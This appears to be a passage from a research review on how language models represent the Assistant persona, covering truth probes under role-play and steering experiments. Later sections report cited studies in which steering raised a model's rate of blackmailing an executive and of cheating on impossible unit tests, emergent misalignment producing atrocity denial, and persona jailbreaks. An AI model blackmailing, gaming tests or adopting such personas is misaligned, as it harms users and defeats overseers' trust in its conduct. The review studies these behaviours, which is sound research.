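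The language of the prompts may also matter, and the three-way comparison used only English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that a direction for the Assistant had a cosine similarity of 0.713 with its English counterpart when built in languages with little training data, and 0.918 when built in well-resourced languages.

### Do story characters really lack the Assistant's core?

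The filter against evenly spread features makes this conclusion hard to assess. It measures evenness with normalised entropy, where $p_k$ is each category's share of a feature's total density across the Assistant, the four roles and the stories:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} p_k \ln p_k$$

A feature that is equally common in all six categories scores 1, and Danilov and colleagues removed every feature that scored above 0.95. By this formula, a feature active in every Assistant and role-play sample would be removed if it was also active in more than about 17 percent of stories. The language-model feature that was active in 21.1 percent of stories scores 0.949, just below the cutoff, so they kept it.

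The filter therefore removes many of the features that could have contradicted the conclusion. It doesn't explain why the surviving trait features are so close to zero in stories, when they could have had densities of 10 or 15 percent. But the model may have other Assistant features that story characters share, and the filter would have removed these before the labelling began. Steering with a sample of the removed features would show whether any of them belong to the Assistant.

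The prompts also differ in a way that could explain some of the results. In the Assistant and role-play samples, the model is answering an emotional user, while in the story samples it is responding to a request for a piece of writing. A feature that makes the model comfort users should therefore be active in the first two settings and inactive in the third, even if it has nothing to do with the Assistant's identity. The same applies to the features for offering help and asking whether there are questions. The features about being a language model are harder to explain this way, but they were also much less consistent across roles. The narrowest one, for being Gemma, was active in 68 percent of the robot's samples but only 11 percent of Jamy's.

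It's also unclear whether any of the measurements capture the characters. The boundary tokens come before the story starts, when the model is about to speak as a narrator. The only measured token inside the generated text is "I", and in the first 50 tokens of a story it may well refer to the narrator or not appear. A low density at the boundary is therefore better evidence about narrators than about a character who speaks three paragraphs later.

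Steering gives more direct evidence about characters, because Danilov and colleagues applied it to every token. Five of Gemma's six trait features changed the roles but not the story characters, and none of Llama's nine trait and identity features changed the story characters. But a lone robot on an abandoned space station has nobody to comfort or take questions from, so a feature for either behavior would have little chance to show an effect. Gemma's remaining trait feature and its two later identity features did affect story characters, so Gemma can give characters some Assistant properties, even if it doesn't normally do so.

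The answer also depends on which features count as the core. Four features at layer 9 make the Assistant interrupt a role or story to comment on it. One was active in every story sample and in no other setting. Together, all the Assistant-inducing features at that layer were about as active in stories as in the Assistant's own replies. Danilov and colleagues treat the interrupting features separately because they are mostly inactive when the Assistant speaks normally. That's reasonable, but it means stories lack certain traits and identity features rather than everything connected with the Assistant.

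### Evidence from authorship and behaviour

The claim that roles stay tied to the Assistant has some independent support. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then read the summaries in each role and judged whether it had written them.

For distinctive roles like the pirate, the best predictor of the answer was a comparison with the Assistant:

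$$\Delta H_A = H_{\text{Assistant}}(\text{text}) - H_{\text{role}}(\text{text})$$

$H$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token as it reads. The pirate tended to claim text that was easier to predict as a pirate than as the Assistant. G. then replaced the Assistant in the formula with each of the 22 other characters. For seven of the eight most distinctive roles, the Assistant was among the three best reference points. This suggests that the Assistant's expectations still matter when the model plays a dragon. However, the evidence is correlational and doesn't include narrated dragons.

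The decisions of played characters show a parallel. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models play characters in worlds taken from books and scripts, and compared each decision with the one the same model made without the persona. In three out of four decisions, the character would have accepted the model's default choice. This is weak evidence for a shared core, since many characters would make the same sensible choice. In the remaining decisions, which are more informative, the model tended to hold back where the character would have pressed on.

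Playing a character and narrating one look less separate when the character is the same in both. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, gave 11 open models scenes containing a fact that a character couldn't know, for example because it was spoken in a language the character didn't understand. The models wrote the character's next line either in role or as the scene's author. Zhang measured how much more often a line used the hidden fact than a matched fact from another version of the scene. For speech in an unknown language, the difference was 82 percentage points when the model played the character and 76 when it wrote as the author. For speech the character couldn't hear, the differences were 87 and 81 points.

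In Zhang's study, playing a character and writing that character's lines led to nearly the same mistake. Zhang didn't examine activations, and Assistant features could differ between the two conditions without affecting this mistake. But the result suggests that part of the gap between roles and stories may come from using different characters and scenes.

Training can also connect the Assistant to characters in stories. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on stories in which helpful and dismissive characters reacted differently to the same trigger. The Assistant mostly picked up the reactions of the characters that resembled it. When a system prompt made the model sarcastic, sarcastic characters had more influence. If similarity matters, researchers looking for an Assistant core in stories should include a polite AI helper as well as the usual characters, such as robots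 and landlords.

### The same character, played and narrated

Danilov and colleagues didn't include a character who is both played and narrated. They used different characters for roles and stories so that features for a particular character wouldn't inflate the overlap. This makes sense when counting all the features that roles and stories share. It matters less for a feature about offering help, which isn't specific to any character. For that feature, using different characters only adds another possible explanation for the result.

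Mr Harrow might tell the tenant, with false sympathy, "I understand how upsetting this must be. Do you have any other questions?" The Assistant could say the same to a user, so the words fit all three conditions. In the role-play, the user writes as the tenant and Mr Harrow answers. In the story, the tenant's message and his answer appear as dialogue. The experimenter supplies the same answer in each condition and reads the activations on its words, as Nadaf did with replies under different system prompts. Because the words are identical, any difference in the activations must come from the context.

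This still leaves the question of whether a feature tracks the Assistant or the act of answering someone. A diary entry by Mr Harrow, also identical in both conditions, helps to separate them:

| Passage | Roles keep part of the Assistant | Feature tracks answering the user | Feature tracks answering anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played Mr Harrow answers the user | Active | Active | Active |
| Played Mr Harrow writes in his diary | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
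| Narrated Mr Harrow answers the tenant | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Narrated Mr Harrow writes in his diary | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

The played diary is the most useful passage for testing the claim about a core. If the trait features are inactive there, they probably relate to conversation. If they are active there but inactive in the narrated diary, the played role shares something with the default Assistant that the narrated character lacks. Both diaries are replies to a user's request, so the requests should be equally neutral. Writing every passage in a plain and a theatrical version would also show whether feature 133 responds to fiction or to theatrical prose.

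The same passages also test the speaker reading of a trait direction, which predicts equal activity whenever Mr Harrow speaks, whether the model plays him or quotes him. A direction active only when the model plays him would fit none of the four readings, because its activity would depend on whose turn it is rather than on who is speaking.

The experiment needs a few dozen characters, from polite helpers to animals, each both played and narrated, because one landlord isn't enough to establish any of this and Poppy and the robot differed so much. The analysis should compare the two versions of each character and treat the character as the unit of analysis, since a thousand more lines from Mr Harrow would mostly make the estimate for him more precise.

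## Testing whether a played role changes what the model represents as true

If part of the Assistant persists when a model plays Mr Harrow, the Assistant's knowledge may persist too. Suppose Mr Harrow sincerely but wrongly believes that sleeping in an unheated room prevents pneumonia. The model can state this belief as Mr Harrow or as the narrator of a story that quotes him. An actor who speaks the line knows it is false, and so does the novelist who wrote it. The model might likewise represent the claim as false in both cases, or playing Mr Harrow might change what the model represents as true.

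Belief is easier to test than cruelty because there is an independent standard for it. The claim about pneumonia is false whoever makes it, but nobody knows how cruel the activations should look when the model plays Mr Harrow. Researchers can train a probe to separate true from false statements while the model isn't playing a role, then check whether the character's false beliefs score closer to true during the role-play.

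Two studies from 2026 ran versions of this test and got seemingly opposite results. Truth readings reversed during a conversation in one study, but barely changed in the other when the model played a historical figure.

### The factuality probe and the margin score

Lampinen, Li and colleagues reported the reversals in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a study mainly of Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and "yes" was correct for about half of them. They put each question in a user message, supplied "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and read the activations on that word. Supplying both answers let them measure how the model represents an answer it would not choose.

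They trained a linear probe on these activations to separate factual from non-factual answers. To summarise its output for a set of questions $Q$, they used a margin score:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q_i \in Q} \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the non-factual one. If "No" scores 2 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −1.5, the question adds 3.5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1, the question adds −2. A negative margin means the probe ranks the false answers above the true ones. A general drift in the activations that raises or lowers both answers' scores equally doesn't affect the margin.

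### The opposite-day control

Lampinen and colleagues first tried a short prompt in which a user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The prompt then gives two examples, including the reply that all the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. After this prompt, the margin for unrelated science questions turned negative. A probe for ethical answers also reversed.

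The model surely hadn't lost its knowledge of physics in three exchanges. More likely, the probe had learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which in ordinary conversation is also the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labeling both sets according to the facts, so that a direction that reverses on opposite day couldn't fit both.

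Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar result in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did poorly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, but training on all the settings together produced a direction that worked in every one. However, steering with this general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering with narrower truth directions improved them. A probe can therefore pass a control like opposite day by reading a direction the model doesn't use when it answers.

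The control also leaves another possibility open. Someone playing opposite day doesn't believe what they are saying, whereas a character with strange beliefs does:

| Property of the factual answer | No conversation | Opposite day | Role with a sincere false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is true in the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The speaker is supposed to give it | Yes | No | No |
| The speaker agrees with it | Yes | Yes | No |

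A probe that works both without a conversation and during a game of opposite day could be tracking either the truth or the speaker's opinion. Distinguishing the two requires a role that sincerely believes something false.

### Reversals during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues tested the new probe on two conversations. One is a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, so the researchers replayed the transcripts as if it had.

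By the end of each conversation, the margin was negative for questions on its topic but roughly unchanged for generic questions. The reversal appeared across nearly all the layers where the probe could read factuality at all. Gemma's own answers changed in the same way:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
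| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

A direction for the speaker's opinion should behave this way, because someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. The margin reversed again when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side as closely as they could, so the result doesn't depend on whether Gemma produced the words.

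The chakras result is the more convincing of the two because the truth of a claim about what chakras do doesn't depend on who is speaking. If the model is playing a conscious being, "Do you experience qualia?" is a question about that being, and "yes" is correct. The probe could then still be tracking truth, with only the meaning of "you" having changed. Both results rest on small samples, though. The consciousness set appears to have about 22 questions, judging from the percentages, and the study covers only a handful of conversations.

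In another test, the model played both sides of a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The probe's margin swung back and forth with the role. An accumulation of claims alone can't explain the swings, because in the later turns the context contained arguments from both sides. The most recent message might explain them, because the margin always swung toward the side that wrote it.

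Lampinen and colleagues also partly undid the chakras reversal by adding an exchange in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin then moved a good way back toward the factual answers. They conclude that the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs in any deeper sense. Smaller models played the role less thoroughly, at least on this measure, with weaker reversals in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and little change in the 4B version.

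### Why stories had less effect

Stories changed the readings much less than conversations did. The researchers had a user ask for a science-fiction story, supplied one as the model's reply, and then asked the questions. The margin barely moved after a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, and it moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious.

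Lampinen and colleagues attribute the difference to how explicit the pretence is. The result also counts against the depiction reading, because the story about the sun depicts many falsehoods and the probe hardly responded to them.

But the questions came at different points. In the conversations, the user asked about chakras while the model was still playing its role. In the story condition, the story had ended and the Assistant was answering as itself. It is therefore hard to tell whether any difference between the conditions comes from the pretence being explicit or from its being over.

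Two extra conditions would separate these explanations. In the first, a visitor in the story would ask an inhabitant of the sun whether anyone can live there, and the probe would read the inhabitant's answer. In the second, the user would end the chakras role-play before asking anything. If explicit pretence is what matters, the probe should still classify the inhabitant's "yes" as false. If the current speaker is what matters, the probe should classify it as true, and the chakras answers should return to normal once the role-play ends.

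### Steering that works in reverse

A probe that reads the answer after it appears can't show what caused it, so Lampinen and colleagues ran a separate experiment on the token just before the reply. They found a direction there that predicted whether the answer would be "yes", and used it to steer the model.

Without a conversation, steering pushed Gemma toward "yes", as intended. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "no" more likely on the chakras questions. In the consciousness conversation, it still made "yes" more likely. An experimenter who validates a direction in one long conversation therefore can't assume it will behave the same way in another.

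This experiment doesn't establish that the factuality direction causes the model's answers, because it used a different direction at a different token. But it is a reason to repeat any steering test at several points in a role-play, since a cruelty direction that works on the first turn might have a different effect on the tenth.

### Fifteen historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues chose characters whose false beliefs are a matter of record. Their 15 main personas include Thucydides, Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Alan Turing, along with generic figures such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, a language model wrote statements of four kinds, with 120 of each kind. For Darwin, they look like this:

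| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **False today** | Era-believed: light travels through an aether | Era-false: the sun orbits the Earth |
| **True today** | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift |

The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements. Both kinds are false and cover similar topics, so they should differ mainly in whether the character would endorse them.

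The study changed models in five ways:

1. A system prompt describes the character's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
2. In-context learning puts up to 32 biographical questions and answers before the test, without naming the character.
3. Persona fine-tuning trains the model on in-character replies to 300 everyday prompts.
4. Open Character Training is a more elaborate training process meant to instil a character deeply.
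5. Emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful data such as bad medical advice, serves as a contrast and involves no historical character.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain statements of fact and rescaled its scores so that, for the model, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. On Llama 3.3 70B, the shift toward "true" was 0.05 for persona fine-tuning, 0.124 for character training and 0.28 for emergent misalignment.

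These figures aren't fully comparable. The historical personas were tested on beliefs such as the existence of the aether, and the misaligned models on denials of atrocities and praise for the people who ordered them. The figures also come from different layers, 0.124 from layer 30 and 0.28 from layer 56. Character training reached 0.201 at layer 56, which removes much of the apparent gap between it and emergent misalignment.

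A judge found the model in character in 98.4 percent of replies, so the small shift for fine-tuned personas doesn't mean that it failed to play the role. But its commitment to the character's false beliefs was weak. When a user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it maintained only 14.2 percent of era-believed claims, compared with 62 percent for the character-trained model.

When challenged, the fine-tuned model playing Darwin stopped defending the aether but stayed in character, saying he was no physicist. Its instructions described Darwin as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty, so it might have been playing the role well. But modesty can't be the whole explanation, because across the 15 characters the fine-tuned models defended 64.9 percent of era-true claims under the same challenge.

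### The protection gap

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a measure called the protection gap, which is easy to mistake for a shift toward truth:

$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{era-believed}} - \Delta_{\text{era-false}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change in the average probe score when the model adopts the persona. With a system prompt, at layer 30, the unscaled score fell by 0.91 for era-believed statements and by 1.88 for era-false ones. Both kinds of statement moved toward "false", but the gap is positive, −0.91 − (−1.88) = +0.97, because the scores for era-believed statements, such as Darwin's aether, fell less.

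Scores fell for true statements too, including ones unrelated to the character. Playing Darwin is unlikely to make a model doubt everything, so the extra text in front of each statement may be shifting the probe's scores. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that truth probes respond to preceding sentences even when they are irrelevant. Taking a difference removes such an effect if it is the same for both kinds of statement.

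The gap was positive for every way of inducing a historical persona and for nearly every character, but some of it does not depend on which character is played. On Llama, 32 biographical facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88, facts about the other historical figures produced 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia-style facts produced 0.33. About 0.21 of the gap is therefore specific to the person. On Qwen 3 8B, only the right person's facts produced a positive gap.

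A separate probe distinguished era-believed from era-false statements with 95.2 percent accuracy, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). This suggests the model can represent what people of a period believed without representing it as true. The probe may also have relied on style, since a superseded theory reads differently from an invented falsehood.

### Emergent misalignment as a contrast

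Role-play may leave the truth direction mostly unchanged, but misaligned models show a larger change for some kinds of false statement. Sturgeon and colleagues tested such models on 13 categories of false statement. On Llama, denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.29 and praise for their perpetrators by 0.27, while plain factual errors, such as naming the wrong capital, rose by 0.01.

Training the misaligned model also rotated the truth direction. The cosine between the directions before and after was 0.58, compared with 0.97 for persona fine-tuning. A rotation could make a new probe misleading, so the researchers also applied the original model's probe to the misaligned model. Scores for denials of atrocities still rose by 0.48. The amount of training did not explain the difference between the two kinds of fine-tuning. With 7,049 examples each, training on Ada Lovelace's answers moved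 the scores for the character's false beliefs by 0.17, while training on bad medical advice moved the scores for the historical falsehoods by 0.44.

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona training selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview. The behavioural evidence only partly supports this. The misaligned Llama defended 56 percent of its misaligned falsehoods, compared with 35 percent of its true statements, which fits a real change of view. But misaligned models also defended false statements about geography at high rates, although the probe scores for these had barely changed, so some of their persistence looks like a general tendency to stand by earlier answers.

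The contrast may also arise because the Assistant is itself a character. Emergent misalignment may have changed that character's opinions, and the truth direction may follow the default character's opinions more closely than those of a temporary role. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a belief that depends on the character in this way. After training on documents stating that Qwen3 believes something false, the model acted as if it believed the falsehood only when a system prompt identified it as Qwen3.

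*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. It suggests testing harmful beliefs, which a model might refuse to role-play. An ordinary Assistant might refuse to play a Holocaust denier, but a model whose default character has become a villain has no reason to refuse.

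### Why the studies disagree

The choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) got reversals from Llama 3.3 70B, the same model in which Sturgeon and colleagues found little change. They wrote system prompts meant to convince the model of falsehoods, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, and kept the most persuasive of 20 prompts for each falsehood. They counted a success only when a truth probe classified both the false answer as true and the real answer as false. This happened for most of the falsehoods, but not the most blatant ones. Reversals also don't require a long conversation, since a system prompt was enough.

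Like the chakras conversation, these prompts state the claims under test. Darwin's system prompt, however, never mentions the aether, so the model has to work out his opinion from what it knows about him. Lampinen and colleagues found that generic questions, which the conversation hadn't touched, kept their normal readings. Claims about the aether may have kept theirs for the same reason.

Even without role-play, stating a claim could affect what the model represents as true in at least two ways. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes that models learn to represent truth because true sentences tend to appear with other true sentences, and false with false. In line with this, putting two false sentences before a factual one made the correct completion less likely. But this mechanism should have lowered the margin for every question after the chakras conversation.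 Schouten and colleagues describe a more selective mechanism, in which the model takes earlier assertions as given and judges related statements accordingly. In that case, a user who quoted a book on chakras at length might produce the same reversal as a model playing a believer.

However, the prompt doesn't always need to state the claims. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) used prompts as short as "Respond as an American conservative Republican", and a fixed truth probe then gave slanted ratings to contested political statements. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the analyses on larger models, including Gemma 3 27B. Personas also changed how other directions related to each other. Across 9,493 common words, "liberal" and "good" were uncorrelated without a prompt (r = 0.02) but strongly correlated under the liberal persona (r = 0.75), and the conservative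 persona reversed the relation. A probe that relies even slightly on approval could therefore give partisan ratings without any change in what the model represents as true. Ratings of contested claims are also easier to shift than ratings of claims about the aether, because the training text contains many people asserting contested claims on both sides.

The position of the probe may matter as much as the content. Lampinen and colleagues probed the word "Yes" or "No" while the character was answering. Kozlowski and colleagues probed the last token before the reply, where the model is preparing to speak as the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues scored freestanding statements, apparently in the user's message, where the character isn't speaking. If the truth direction tracks the current speaker's opinion, Darwin's views should have little effect on the score of a statement he isn't making.

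| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues | Kozlowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Conversation in a role | Historical persona | Persuasive system prompt | One-line political persona |
| Context discusses the claims | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | No |
| Probe reads | The character's answer | A freestanding statement | An answer added to a question | The token before the reply |
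| Probe learned from | Questions and answers in a chat | Plain statements outside a chat | Questions and answers in a chat | Statements with no persona |
| Result | Reversal on the topic | Small shift | Reversal for most facts | Slant toward the persona's side |

The way Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe could also hide a change in what the model represents as true. When statements appeared in a chat format, the probe still ranked true ones above false ones 92 percent of the time at layer 56 of Llama, but it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. A small shift at layer 30 is therefore weak evidence that no such change occurred, and the results from layer 56 deserve more weight.

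The studies also measure slightly different things. A margin turns negative as soon as the false answer overtakes the true one, even if both scores change only slightly. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't pair "there is an aether" with "there is no aether", so their scale can show that a falsehood moved but not that it overtook the corresponding truth.

Even a full reversal might leave some of the model's representations unchanged. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. They had the unmodified model read answers written by a version of itself trained to accept such facts, because its own answers didn't accept them in the same way. They then used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong".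 The lens found more of these words when the prompt contained a false fact than when it didn't, so the unmodified model still registered the fact as false.

A linear probe might have classified the same facts as true. One did so for Slocum and colleagues, although their prompted models tended to abandon the falsehoods when challenged. One explanation is that the probe detects what counts as true in the present context, while another part of the activations encodes doubt about it. Nobody appears to have used both methods on the same model and prompts.

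### The comparison that would settle it

The simplest way to reconcile the two main studies is to ask Darwin about the aether in the format that Lampinen and colleagues used. The model plays Darwin, the question is whether light travels through an aether, and the probe reads both possible answers. The experimenter varies what came before and who is answering:

| Who answers, and after what | Probe tracks the model's own knowledge | Probe tracks the speaker's opinion | Probe tracks what the text has asserted |
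|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, after explaining the aether | Factual | Reversed | Reversed |
| Darwin, after an equally long talk about barnacles | Factual | Reversed | Factual |
| A modern physicist, after Darwin has explained the aether | Factual | Factual | Reversed |
| The Assistant, after the role-play has ended | Factual | Factual | Reversed |

The barnacles conversation tests whether a character's belief affects the probe only after the character states it. If the margin reverses in that conversation, the small shifts for historical personas probably came from reading statements outside the character's turn, or from the probe itself. If the margin reverses only after Darwin has explained the aether, the shifts were small because the topic had not come up.

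Having the physicist answer separates the effect of a role from the effect of a premise. The text before the question is the same as in the first condition except for a short label saying who answers next, and the answer is also the same. Any difference in how the model represents Darwin's "yes" and the physicist's "yes" would have to come from the change of speaker.

Each condition should use both kinds of probe, one trained on chats and one on plain statements, and should repeat the reading with the claim in the user's message. It should also include the opposite claim every time, so that the same data can provide both studies' measures. The experiment needs characters besides Darwin, since the model may be unsure what he thought about light. A sensible check is to ask the model beforehand, outside the role, what each character believed, and to keep only the beliefs it gets right.

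## Steering the model's own replies and its stories about others

A probe that reads Darwin's answer correctly may rely on information that the model never uses. Steering tests whether the model uses it by changing the activations while keeping the prompt fixed. A cruelty direction affects enacted cruelty if adding it makes the model treat users cruelly, and depicted cruelty if adding it makes the characters in the model's stories cruel. Most steering studies measure only one of these effects.

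### The procedure

The full test applies one direction at several strengths in four tasks:

| Task | Example | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as the Assistant | Help with a letter about late rent | How the Assistant treats the user |
| Play a role | Answer a tenant as a landlord | How the landlord treats the tenant |
| Write about a character | Tell a story about a landlord and a tenant in January | What the landlord does; separately, the narrator's attitude |
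| Judge a third party | Read a fixed account of a landlord who repaired the heating late | How cruel the model thinks the landlord was; separately, the penalty it recommends |

The role and story prompts should leave the landlord's character open, because a strong description can hide the effect of steering. Mr Harrow would be a poor choice because steering could hardly make him crueller. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering changed whether a model chose extraverted or introverted statements, but it had no effect at any strength once the prompt described an extraverted character. The description may have determined the answer, so this result doesn't establish that the direction affects the Assistant and not its roles.

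Wu and Henriksson steered models both while they wrote short answers and while they graded them. If an "evil" grader takes off marks, it may be treating the student unkindly, or it may be finding more faults in the answer. The judging task needs two scores because a harsh verdict has the same two possible causes. If a model rates the landlord no crueller than before but recommends a heavier penalty, the model itself has probably become harsher.

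The steps are as follows:

1. Scale the direction to a fixed length and choose strengths on both sides of zero, expressed as fractions of the typical activation length.
2. Add the direction only on tokens that the model writes. Steering on the prompt as well could change how the model reads the tenant's message, so that belongs in a separate run.
3. Generate many outputs for every task and strength, and do the same with random directions of equal length.
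4. Have a judge who doesn't know the strength score the speaker, the character and the narrator separately.
5. Score coherence in every task, and compare tasks only at strengths where all the outputs still make sense.
6. Repeat the test later in a conversation, since Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction's effect can reverse.

### Stated preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues used their story-derived emotion directions to change which activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred. They listed 64 activities, had the model choose one from every possible pair, shown in both orders, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

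The researchers then steered half the activities at a strength of 0.5, meaning half the typical activation length. The "blissful" direction raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of winning would have a 77 percent chance after the "blissful" change and a 15 percent chance after the "hostile" one.

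Across 35 directions, the steering effect correlated strongly with how well each direction had predicted the model's preferences without steering (r = 0.85). An emotion's pleasantness also correlates strongly with how its direction relates to preference (r = 0.76), so a single axis from unpleasant to pleasant could produce most of the pattern, and the 35 results don't count as independent confirmations.

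It's also unclear whether the steering changed the Assistant at all. Sofroniew and colleagues added the directions to the words for the activity in the user's question, not to the reply. When asked to describe a steered activity, the model called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity" at strength 0.3. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, it no longer mentioned fraud and talked about making someone's day brighter. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the activity seeming nicer to an Assistant whose preferences hadn't changed.

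### Blackmail and cheating

The blackmail evaluation is better evidence about enacted traits because it measures what the model does. Small pushes, a tenth as strong as those in the preference test, dramatically changed how often the model blackmailed the executive:

| Direction | Subtracted at 0.05 | No steering | Added at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

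Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both lowered the blackmail rate, so the pleasantness of the emotion doesn't explain this result. Sofroniew and colleagues ran the test on an earlier version of the model because the final version recognised the evaluation so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

The directions came from stories about people who lose jobs, heirlooms and favourite trees. Adding one of these directions to the model's activations changed what an AI agent did in an office, so a direction learned from depiction can change the model's own behaviour. This counts against the simple depiction reading, which predicts that the model will talk about desperation without acting on it.

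Steering with the "desperate" direction also changed how often the model cheated on a programming task whose unit tests were impossible to pass honestly. The rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent with the direction subtracted at a strength of 0.1 to about 70 percent with it added at the same strength. In one steered run, the model cheated without any visible sign of desperation in its text.

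These results don't show that the direction represents the Assistant's own desperation. If it did, steering should leave other characters unchanged, which these evaluations don't measure. The blackmailer isn't quite the Assistant either, because the system prompt gives the model the role of Alex, an AI employed by a consulting firm, though that role is very close to the default. Sofroniew and colleagues also steered throughout the evaluation. If that included the emails the model was reading, steering may have made the executive seem more desperate too.

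### "He feels" and "I feel"

The same study includes a small comparison between the Assistant and someone else. The researchers asked the model "How do you feel?" and "How does he feel?", without saying who "he" was, and supplied the first two words of each answer. Steering made the matching emotion word more likely in both cases, but the full answers differed. With the "desperate" direction, the model said that he was begging and had called 58 times, but said of itself, "I feel like I'm functional and responsive right now." With the "angry" direction, it said that he had clenched fists and bared teeth, but that it was itself "functioning properly".

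These answers suggest that the directions affect other people's emotions more than the Assistant's, but there are simpler explanations. The researchers steered only as far as "He feels", so steering only had to change the next word, and the model could then invent details to fit it. The Assistant's training may also make it cautious about claiming feelings. In the blackmail evaluation, much weaker steering had a large effect on the model's behavior, though it was applied for much longer. A reply task should therefore measure what the model does as well as what it says about itself.

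### The toxic persona feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for features behind the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice and insecure code, then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to see which features became more active. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. They limited the steering strength for each feature so that no more than 10 percent of replies were incoherent.

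The most effective was feature 10, labelled the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In one example, two wartime pilots joke about the attacks they flew. In chat logs, it was most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona, such as a career counsellor who disregards ethics and the law.

Adding the feature made GPT-4o answer users like a comically evil character. It recommended more illegal actions but didn't make more factual errors. Subtracting the feature reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

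The quotes fit both the speaker reading, because the nasty person is the one talking, and the shared-concept reading, because they depict nastiness. The printed examples also include a mock-patriotic history of Texas in which the narrator, not a quoted speaker, is sarcastic. An experimenter could separate the readings by comparing the pilots' conversation with a sober account of the same attacks without quotes. Steering GPT-4o while it wrote about pilots would be another test, but Wang and colleagues measured the effects on replies to users.

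Of the other top features, one is active on sarcastic reported speech, another on sarcastic quotes from fictional characters, and a third on long passages of satirical bad advice. In chat logs, all three were most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. A rise in misalignment could therefore come partly from GPT-4o writing satire, although the grader was meant to exclude satirical answers by counting them as incoherent.

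### Similar features in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. They chose 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link with misalignment, and 25 of these caused misaligned replies when added. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned replies 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

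As a control, they steered each model with 50 random features from among those that fine-tuning had strongly shifted, which is a harder test than using random directions. In three models, the best misalignment rate averaged 0.06 to 0.20 percent for the random features and 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen ones. These figures don't include Gemma 3, so its 62 percent result lacks a matching control.

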